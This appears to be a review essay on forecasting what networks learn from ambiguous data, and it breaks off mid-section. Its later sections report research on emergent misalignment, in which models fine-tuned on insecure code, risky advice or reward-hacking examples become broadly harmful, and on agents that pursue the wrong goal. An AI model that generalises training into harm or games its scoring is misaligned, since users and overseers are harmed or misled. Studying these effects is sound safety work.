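We may correctly predict when a network will master its training task without knowing what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Two rules can give the same answer on every training example and different answers elsewhere, so the training data alone don't determine which one the network learns. An ordinary test set can't show which one it learned, because it comes from the same source as the training data and both rules get all of it right.

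### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A learner could move the first auxiliary in the sentence (the surface rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence). Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give these examples:

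| Statement | Surface rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the first statement, the relative clause comes at the end, so the first auxiliary is also the main one. In the second, it interrupts the main clause, which linguists call centre embedding. If all the training questions are like the first, they fit both the surface rule and the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one. Researchers can then find out which rule a network learned by testing it on sentences like the second, where the hierarchical rule gives 100% accuracy and the surface rule gives 0%.

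Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary transformers fail this test. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that they had stopped training too early. Average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences was below 40% when accuracy on familiar ones levelled off, but a little below 90% after 300,000 steps. On a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, it rose from under 50% to a little under 80%. Murty and colleagues call this late improvement structural grokking. In ordinary grokking a network moves from memorising to generalising, but here it already generalises to new sentences of the familiar kind and moves from one general rule to another.

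Success also depended on depth. Of the ten seeds trained at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers, most succeeded at intermediate depths and few or none at the extremes. Weight norm and attention sparsity grew in every network, including those that failed. But the networks of the best depth scored highest on tree-structuredness, which measures how closely a tree-shaped computation can approximate the network's own. Murty and colleagues say this measure can predict the best depth, but they compared only three depths on each task and already knew which was best.

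### What in the data decides

The standard training set for this experiment also contains a task in which the network repeats a statement. These statements can include centre embedding without showing how to form the difficult questions. Qin and colleagues varied only this part of the data and trained 50 networks on each version, each from a different random seed. When there were no statements to repeat, or none with centre embedding, no network learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the statements had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. The researchers argue that neighbouring words are enough to match subjects with verbs in simple sentences, while centre embedding makes the network keep track of two subjects and two verbs at once.

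Small changes in the training mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with simpler ones made the networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. They reliably learned the surface rule when 99% of the statements were simple and 1% were centre-embedded. When all the statements were simple, they followed neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly chance.

That last result makes sense if a network needs varied data before it learns any general rule. Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the number of different sentence structures among 50,000 centre-embedded statements:

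| Different structures | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the network applies the hierarchical rule only to structures like those it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with different results for different seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule applied generally |

They measure instability by the average change in accuracy on unfamiliar questions between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that swung between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint would score 0.6, even if its accuracy on familiar questions stayed at 100%. When they varied the mixture of simple and centre-embedded statements, the runs that settled down ended at either 0% or 100% on unfamiliar questions.

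Someone who knew the mixture could therefore predict the rule fairly well at the extremes, but could only give odds in between. Qin and colleagues found these ranges by running all the versions on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words. The pattern may hold for other data, but the numbers 5 and 50 probably won't.

### Same data, different strategies

Natural text can fit more than one rule even when nobody designed it to be ambiguous. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier varied. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

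The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A model that does this will label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as implied by "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, so a forecast based on one seed would have been accurate for most of HANS but not for these pairs.

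Picking the run with the best ordinary score is unlikely to solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two BERT models 1,000 times each on another task. For the smaller model, the best 15% of runs on one set of examples scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on a second set. The differences between runs were mostly noise from the choice of test examples. Real differences between runs were about ten times as big for the larger model, so the result depends on the model.

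Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that McCoy's models also fall into groups on the loss surface. They took pairs of models, A and B, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

mixed weights = α × weights of A + (1 − α) × weights of B

If models A and B each have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture of the two has a loss of 0.7, the barrier between them is 0.2. There was little or no barrier between models that resisted the word-overlap shortcut, or between models that relied on it. There was usually a large barrier between a model from one group and a model from the other, as if the two groups lay in separate basins.

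Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers on ordinary validation examples, so they could sort the models without using HANS. A model's group predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of the loss surface around it did. They also found that models near the boundary behaved a little like the other group, so *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) slightly overstates the match when it calls the division by basin and the division by HANS score essentially equivalent. The group that resisted the word-overlap shortcut tended to do worse on another part of HANS, where the shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies every clause inside it.

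On a third task, recognising paraphrased questions, models near the centre of their group became more firmly part of it as fine-tuning went on. Juneja and colleagues suggest that early checkpoints could therefore reveal a model's final strategy, though they did not measure how accurate such predictions would be. A developer would also need other runs for comparison, because the groups can only be identified by comparing several models. Ordinary validation performance also differed between the groups, so it may indicate something about strategy after all.

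### Could simplicity have predicted the winner?

Networks often learn simple functions first, but a forecaster has to choose the measure of simplicity before seeing which rule the network learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A counting rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. So "(())" passes both rules, "((()" fails both, and "))((" passes only the counting rule. Every training string either passed both rules or failed both.

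Nesting is counting plus a further condition, so judging simplicity by the number of conditions would have led a forecaster to predict counting every time. This prediction was mostly right for one-layer networks, but only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards counting, and three-layer networks varied greatly. Weight decay, which people often expect to favour simpler solutions, made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers and nesting more likely in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the training settings.

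Eighteen of the 90 one-layer networks followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, so a forecast that considered only those two rules would have been wrong about them. That shortcut would give the right answer on only about three quarters of the training strings, yet these networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar stage, but no network trained with weight decay still used the shortcut at the end of training.

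The evidence from English doesn't support a simple forecast either. According to Qin and colleagues, Ahuja and others used a Bayesian comparison to argue that transformers prefer the hierarchical rule because it describes English syntax more simply. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why networks learn the surface rule first or why results differ between random seeds. Their own results are also hard to explain this way, because changing the statements that networks were trained to repeat changed which question rule they learned, even though both rules stayed the same. A measure of simplicity that covered all the training data might predict the outcome better, since a network that needs sentence structure for one task can reuse it for another. None of these studies chose such a measure in advance and tested it on a new mixture of training data.

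### Does looking inside add anything?

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each network's rule from its internal activity on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

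The table shows how well the researchers could rank held-out networks using different kinds of evidence. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every nesting network ranked above every non-nesting one.

| Evidence | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
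| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The settings alone are therefore the better guide when other networks with the same settings are available. The internal evidence is useful for a new combination of depth and weight decay, where the settings are almost no help in forecasting. The researchers needed to know the nesting rule to define the heads. The general statistics don't require knowing the rule, but someone has to fit them to networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known.

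Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 79 small language models trained to form questions, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, so ordinary test accuracy could not distinguish them. In 59 of them, an early attention head focused on the main-clause auxiliary. The paper's figures imply that about 76% of these 59 mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of the other 20. Knowing whether a model has such a head therefore improves predictions of which rule it follows, but only modestly.

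These heads don't necessarily cause the behaviour they predict. When the researchers forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less closely, but networks with the more common type followed it more closely. The more common type's attention pattern had therefore been making those networks follow the rule less closely. In the question models, disabling the relevant heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

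Spreading attention evenly also lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation that does no harm on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on other kinds of data.

Biderman and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation has found a real mechanism by using it to make predictions on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can pass this test without identifying the mechanism. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that in one transformer that learned to copy strings of brackets, every attention pattern that looked meaningful was misleading, because information can bypass attention. Li and colleagues could check their reading of the patterns against hundreds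 of networks, which the developer of a single large model can't do.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Rewards can also fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so agents earned the same reward whether they were going for the coin or the end, and their scores did not show which goal they had learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

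The mistake became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin grew. These levels remove the ambiguity, because an agent that ignores a coin in the middle of a level loses the reward. Qin's centre-embedded statements, by contrast, left the training questions ambiguous and changed only the network's preference between the rules. To vary the coin's position, though, a developer first has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. A large training set may contain many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

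### Tests on language models

Pretraining on natural text can determine which rule for forming questions a network later learns. Qin and colleagues cite work by Mueller and others in which transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text generalised hierarchically after fine-tuning on question formation, following grammatical structure rather than word order. Results from networks trained from random weights may therefore not carry over to pretrained models given the same ambiguous examples.

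Li and colleagues describe two recent tests in which causal evidence helped predict behaviour. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that internal features that played a causal role on familiar inputs predicted a language model's errors under simulated changes in the data better than features that did not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns in a counting task to construct a "visual illusion", an input that should make the model fail in a particular way. The model's failure supported their explanation. This second test is closer to a forecast than a correlation across finished models is, because the explanation implied a specific mistake.

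In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that when a language model receives harder inputs, the activity in its last layer concentrates in fewer dimensions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the concentration rose steadily across five levels of mathematical difficulty, with correlations above 0.89. It also rose when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions. The trend is clear for whole datasets but noisy for single questions. A developer could use it as a warning that a set of inputs is difficult or unfamiliar for the model, but it doesn't show which of two rules the model will apply to them.

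## Can the effect of fine-tuning data be predicted before training on it?

Fine-tuning data can also fit more than one rule. If every answer in a dataset gives risky financial advice, a model could learn to give bad advice about money or to give bad advice about everything, and either would lower the loss. Developers would like to know before training which rule the model will learn. Researchers have tried to predict this from the effect of a single update, the effect of removing examples from a training run, and the model's internal activity on the new data.

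### How one update changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's answers to others. The idea is easiest to see in a model that gives each yes-or-no question a single score and converts it into p, the probability of answering "yes". Suppose one small gradient step teaches the model to answer "yes" to question u. On another question, o, the log-probability of "yes" changes by

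change in ln pₒ ≈ η × (1 − pₒ) × K × (1 − pᵤ)

Here η is the learning rate. The last factor is the gap between the model's answer and the target, so an example the model already gets right has little effect on anything. K measures how similar the two questions are to this particular model. To get it, multiply each weight's effect on one score by its effect on the other, then add up the products over all the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and pₒ starting at 50%, some made-up cases look like this:

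| Other question | K | pᵤ before the step | pₒ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | 20% | 54% |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 20% | 50.1% |
| Opposed | −2 | 20% | 46% |
| Similar, but the model already knew the training answer | 2 | 98% | 50.1% |

With more than two possible answers, the three factors become matrices and vectors but play the same roles. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the network also gave "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its answer for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

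A language model's answer has many tokens, each chosen from a large vocabulary, so the full calculation is unwieldy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which tries to stop models from refusing harmless requests, analyses only the first token of the answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If it runs for too long, even the better answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland use the one-step account to explain this, attributing it to a "squeezing effect". If a model gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a gradient step against the third answer lowers its score and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. The second answer has become less likely although no training example was against it. If it was the better answer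 in the pair, it becomes more likely only if its own updates outweigh this loss.

They also suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Both problems were already known, so these are explanations rather than forecasts. The formula is reliable only for a small step, because K changes along with the weights. Ren assumes that the ranking of how strongly examples affect one another stays fairly stable during training. This is a weaker assumption than lazy learning, in which the features hardly change.

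In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report a harsh test of forecasts based on gradient similarity. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and used gradients at one checkpoint to predict how removing training data would change the loss about a hundred steps later. The predictions were almost uncorrelated with the results of retraining. Gradient similarity may well be more stable in a large pretrained model during light fine-tuning, but a developer would have to check that before relying on these forecasts.

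### What retraining on different data would do

An influence function extends the calculation from one step to a whole run. Give each training example a weight w, which is 1 if the example is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't. Let f(w) be the trained model's loss on some test question. The approximation is

f(w) ≈ f(all examples) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

Each derivative is the rate at which the final loss would change if training put slightly more weight on example i. Suppose the loss is 2.00 and two examples have derivatives of −0.03 and 0.01. Leaving out the first should raise the loss to 2.03, and leaving out both should give 2.02. Researchers can instead fit a similar formula, called a datamodel, to experiments. They train many models on random subsets of the data and use regression to estimate how each example's presence affects the output.

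These methods can be used to predict either how a new model would behave, on average, if trained from scratch on the altered data, or how one particular run would have ended with different data but the same initial weights and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that part of the error in predicting an individual new model is unavoidable, because models trained on identical data still differ. Holding the randomness fixed removes that part. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two predictions, although they can differ. In a particular run, for example, late examples tend to have more influence than early ones.

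Ilyas and Engstrom calculated the derivatives exactly for particular runs, by working backwards from the final model through every update. They then removed random sets of examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods had correlations of about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for the language model. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the method uses a straight-line approximation around the full dataset.

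These predictions are excellent, but a developer can't make them before training on the data, because the method needs a finished run to differentiate. It also takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself for each test question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the influence of every example on many questions at once. Removing a random 1% of the data is also a mild change, and a developer is more likely to remove a whole topic or add a new one.

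Lee and colleagues found that the method fails over long training runs. At each step back through the training of their 86-million-parameter model, the tracked quantity grew by 0.4–0.5%. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. When they capped the growth, all the scores were finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which is close to chance with so few tests. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86–0.99.

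Even the accurate rankings were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. But the most influential blocks, whether helpful or harmful, came from the same types of data across runs. One of these types was worked arithmetic examples. With all the worked examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removals of the same size. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so they may have mattered partly because they taught the format.

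The effect of fine-tuning data also depends on the starting model, so measurements of the data alone cannot fully predict it. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, a model first trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while one first trained on web text solved 26.

### Comparing the data with a trait

A persona vector, the subject of Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers average the activity over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't, then subtract:

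persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The process is automatic and needs only a description of the trait. Anthropic focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activity while the model writes makes the model show that trait.

The same direction can be used to screen training data. The projection of a response is how far its activity lies along the vector. The projection difference compares the training responses with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

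projection difference = average projection of training responses − average projection of the model's own responses

If the training responses average 3.0 on the evil vector and the model's own responses average 0.5, the difference is 2.5, and fine-tuning should make the model more evil. A dataset with a difference of 0.2 should have a much smaller effect. Subtracting the model's own average fits the one-step account, in which an example has little effect if the model would have given that answer anyway.

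Like the one-step formula, this method needs no training on the new data, but it is meant to forecast the result of a whole fine-tuning run rather than a single update. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* describes the projection difference as highly predictive of how behaviour shifts. A high correlation across datasets would let a developer rank them by risk, but converting a score into a rate of harmful answers would also require results from earlier fine-tuning of the same model. The larger limitation is that the method can only predict changes in traits that someone has already thought of.

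### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case that tests all these methods. They took safety-trained language models and fine-tuned them to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Broadly harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

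Control experiments showed that the insecure code alone didn't cause the broader harmful behaviour. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write similar code without becoming broadly harmful. A method that uses only the responses could therefore miss this difference, because the prompt changes what the same response implies about the assistant.

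Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Taylor and colleagues found something similar after training on harmless examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and so did the answers with the most upvotes, though to a lesser degree. A developer who screened the data for obviously bad advice would probably have let the upvoted answers through.

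The harm is also uneven. The table gives average harmlessness scores, out of 100, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. The last column shows scores for versions of the questions that use JSON, a structured data format.

| Topic of the question | Before | After | After, JSON version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's wish | 100 | 78 | 92 |
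| Being bored | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Making money quickly | 97 | 80 | 97 |
| Gender roles | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Someone who tested only the question about gender roles would have concluded that the fine-tuning had almost no effect. A useful forecast would have to cover which questions the model will answer badly, as well as how harmful it will be on average.

### Why the harm spreads

One explanation is that different kinds of bad advice share an internal direction in the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on similar directions for misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature whose activity best predicted misalignment. If fine-tuning strengthens such a direction, the change can affect answers on any topic.

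That still leaves open why the model doesn't learn to be harmful only on the topic it trained on. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues compared the broad solution with a narrow one and found that the broad one was easier to learn, using measures of efficiency and stability. This is plausible, since a narrow solution has to detect when the topic is finance as well as produce bad advice, and training on only financial questions doesn't reward that detection. Counting conditions like this was a poor guide to which bracket rule a network would learn, so it helps that they measured the difference. But the comparison requires having both solutions, so it can explain the result but not forecast it.

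Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured overlap, meaning how much of the model's activity on a test question lay in the main directions used by the training questions. After fine-tuning, they measured how well the changes in activity on the training questions could reconstruct the change on the test question. In a middle layer, overlap at the question's last token explained about 84% of the variation in this second measure, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the final layer, overlap with the training directions explained only 26%. This approach resembles Ren and Sutherland's similarity factor, but it concerns changes in representations. The model's activity on a question can shift in the same direction as on the training questions without its answer becoming harmful.

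### Does misalignment arrive suddenly?

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that misalignment emerged in an abrupt transition during fine-tuning. They used a very small LoRA adapter, a set of added weights that is trained while the original model stays unchanged. Their adapter could alter the model's activity in only one direction, so they could track how that direction rotated during training. If the rotation always occurred when misalignment began, developers could use it as a warning.

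Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signal in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using both a one-direction adapter and a larger one. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. To detect a turn at step t, they compared the adapter's weights v five steps before and five steps after:

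turn at t = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

The value is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. A spike appeared around step 200 in the first phase but not in later phases, and the researchers saw no match between the spike and the rate of harmful answers.

A difference in answer length also misled them at first about how quickly safe advice could undo the misalignment. Training on forty safe examples caused a large drop in harmful answers, and further training on risky advice didn't bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the fast recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. A forecast based only on the content of the advice would have missed this effect of length.

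Zhang and colleagues instead tried to predict which test questions would receive harmful answers. For each question, they measured the model's activity along 150 random directions before fine-tuning, then used a form of linear regression to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. The typical error fell from 24–27 points to 16–21.

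This is weaker than a forecast, because the regression was fitted to other questions' scores after the same fine-tuning. To make a forecast, a developer would need to fit it on one fine-tuned model and apply it unchanged to another. The activity may also mostly encode how dangerous a question is, which would help predict the scores of almost any model. Activity from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, predicted the scores about as well. But the scores can't depend only on the starting model, since fine-tuning it on different datasets led to different patterns of harm.

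The three findings conflict less than they seem to. A question's vulnerability may depend partly on the starting model, even if when harm appears depends on the details of the run. The spike Rao and colleagues saw in the first phase could be the kind of turn Turner and colleagues described. Later phases started from an adapter that already had a direction, so there was less reason to expect the same turn. Rao and colleagues' evidence that the spike was unrelated to behaviour is also indirect, because they compare a spike in the one-direction adapter with a graph of harmful answers for the larger adapter.

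Noise in the tests may also account for some of the disagreement. Rao and colleagues used eight questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30, so a gradual decline in the scores could look like a jump. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule and found that results from a small set of questions can be misleading. With 24 questions, a run with lower training loss sometimes scored up to 19 points better on alignment or harmlessness than a run with higher loss, as if it had found a safer solution. With 200 or more questions, the largest such gap was about 4 points. In most cases, the further the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became. How much the model has learned from the harmful data may therefore be a more reliable warning than any single turn in its weights, though a developer can only measure it once training has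 begun.

Separating these possibilities would take several seeds, closely spaced checkpoints, hundreds of questions and datasets matched for length. None of the studies combines all of these, and Rao and colleagues tested only one model.

### Changing the context of the training data

If the effect of training on insecure code depends on what the user asked for, a developer could change the request and keep the code. One way to do this is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, such as "write code with security flaws", to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model.

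The one-step formula suggests two reasons why this should work. First, the instruction makes the bad answer more likely before the update, so the gap is smaller. If the instruction raises the answer's probability from 1% to 60%, the gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.40 and the update is about two and a half times weaker. Second, the instruction makes the training prompt less similar to an ordinary question. If that halves K, the effect on ordinary questions is about five times weaker in total. The model can fit the data by learning to follow the instruction, with less change to how it behaves without it.

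Tan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a dataset whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When training included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Also in 2025, Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction protects better if it brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning. A developer can measure this in advance, and so predict with little compute which instruction will work best.

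Anthropic's preventative steering, one of the uses listed in the LessWrong post *Persona vectors*, applies a similar idea to the model's internal activations. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to these activations, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

Both methods require the developer to know which trait to guard against, which can be hard to guess, as the upvoted chemistry answers show. Inoculation also leaves the model able to produce the behaviour, and a user who writes something close to the training instruction may trigger it. Adding any text to the training prompts makes them less like ordinary questions, so a fair test compares inoculation with a neutral instruction of the same length. Inoculation may also impair a wanted skill that is hard to separate from the unwanted trait, because an instruction that makes the whole answer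 less surprising to the model weakens the updates for both.

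## Can we foresee which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen?

Before fine-tuning, a developer can read the answers the model will train on. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes those answers itself during training, so to forecast the result, a developer has to predict both what the model will try and what the scoring will reward.

### How a rare behaviour grows

As an idealised case, suppose every update multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour, p/(1 − p), by 1.05. A behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1% reaches 50% after about 142 updates, and one that starts at 0.001% takes about 236.

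| Updates | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 95% | 15% |
| 250 | 99.5% | 66% |

The second behaviour is initially a hundred times rarer than the first but needs only 94 more updates. If a developer sampled 10,000 answers before training, the first behaviour would probably appear about ten times and the second not at all, yet either could dominate by update 250.

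In practice, reinforcement learning can miss rare behaviours, because a behaviour has to occur in a sampled answer before a reward can strengthen it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual calculation. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, often divided by how much those rewards vary. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many of the paper's experiments used batches of 768 answers. A behaviour with a 0.1% chance per answer would appear in 54% of such batches, and one with a 0.001% chance in fewer than 1%.

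The average update is also weaker when the behaviour is rare. In the simplest case, with two possible behaviours and one adjustable score that decides between them, the log-odds of a behaviour with probability p rise in proportion to p(1 − p). An update that multiplies the odds by 1.05 when p is 50% multiplies them by only about 1.0002 when p is 0.1%. A behaviour that starts a hundred times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as long to reach 50%. Dividing the update by the variation in rewards partly corrects for this. Many methods also limit how far one update can move a probability, and an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Forecasters therefore have to measure the growth rate rather than assume it.

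### New abilities or old ones?

RL cannot reinforce a correct solution that the model never samples, so it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

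In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problems A and B each in 5% of attempts, and RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it to zero on B. The average success rate rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

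A model given enough attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that current RL brings out reasoning already present in the base model, whereas distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) can add new reasoning.

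One reply is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends on the task, even with the same training. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics mostly raised its one-attempt score and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the one-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the change in pass@1024 on a coding benchmark.

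They also compared how the model solved 240 questions before and after RL. After RL, it used fewer distinct strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

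Their theory explains both results without assuming that RL creates new strategies. In a simplified model, RL keeps the strategies that earn the most reward on the training problems, in the same proportions to one another as before. If a base model uses three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and training rewards only the last two, the trained model will use those two 75% and 25% of the time. It will then do better on other problems that need those two and lose the ability to solve problems that need the first. Predicting this for a real model would require a list of its strategies and the problems each one solves, which nobody has.

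Another reply is that RL can combine skills the model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such a combination counts as a new ability, because the complete line of reasoning was absent from the base model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that already knew two functions, f and g, learned through RL to compute f(g(x)). In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some could carry out each step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, they sometimes produced a complete solution, and RL then led to large gains.

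Qu proposes to turn this into a forecast. Before RL, a developer would measure how often the model produces a complete solution in a large number of attempts and how well it does each step by itself:

- If both are high, RL should mainly make the model more reliable.
- If it can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, RL may fail without some supervised examples first.
- If it can't do the steps, it needs other training before RL.

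The developer would record the classification before seeing the results. Some evidence suggests that this is a better guide than ordinary accuracy. Qu reports that Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k predicted the results of RL much better than accuracy after fine-tuning did. Higher accuracy after fine-tuning sometimes went with worse RL results.

### Extrapolating an RL run

Developers can also forecast how high a score will go without knowing which strategies will produce it. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the average score R at compute C:

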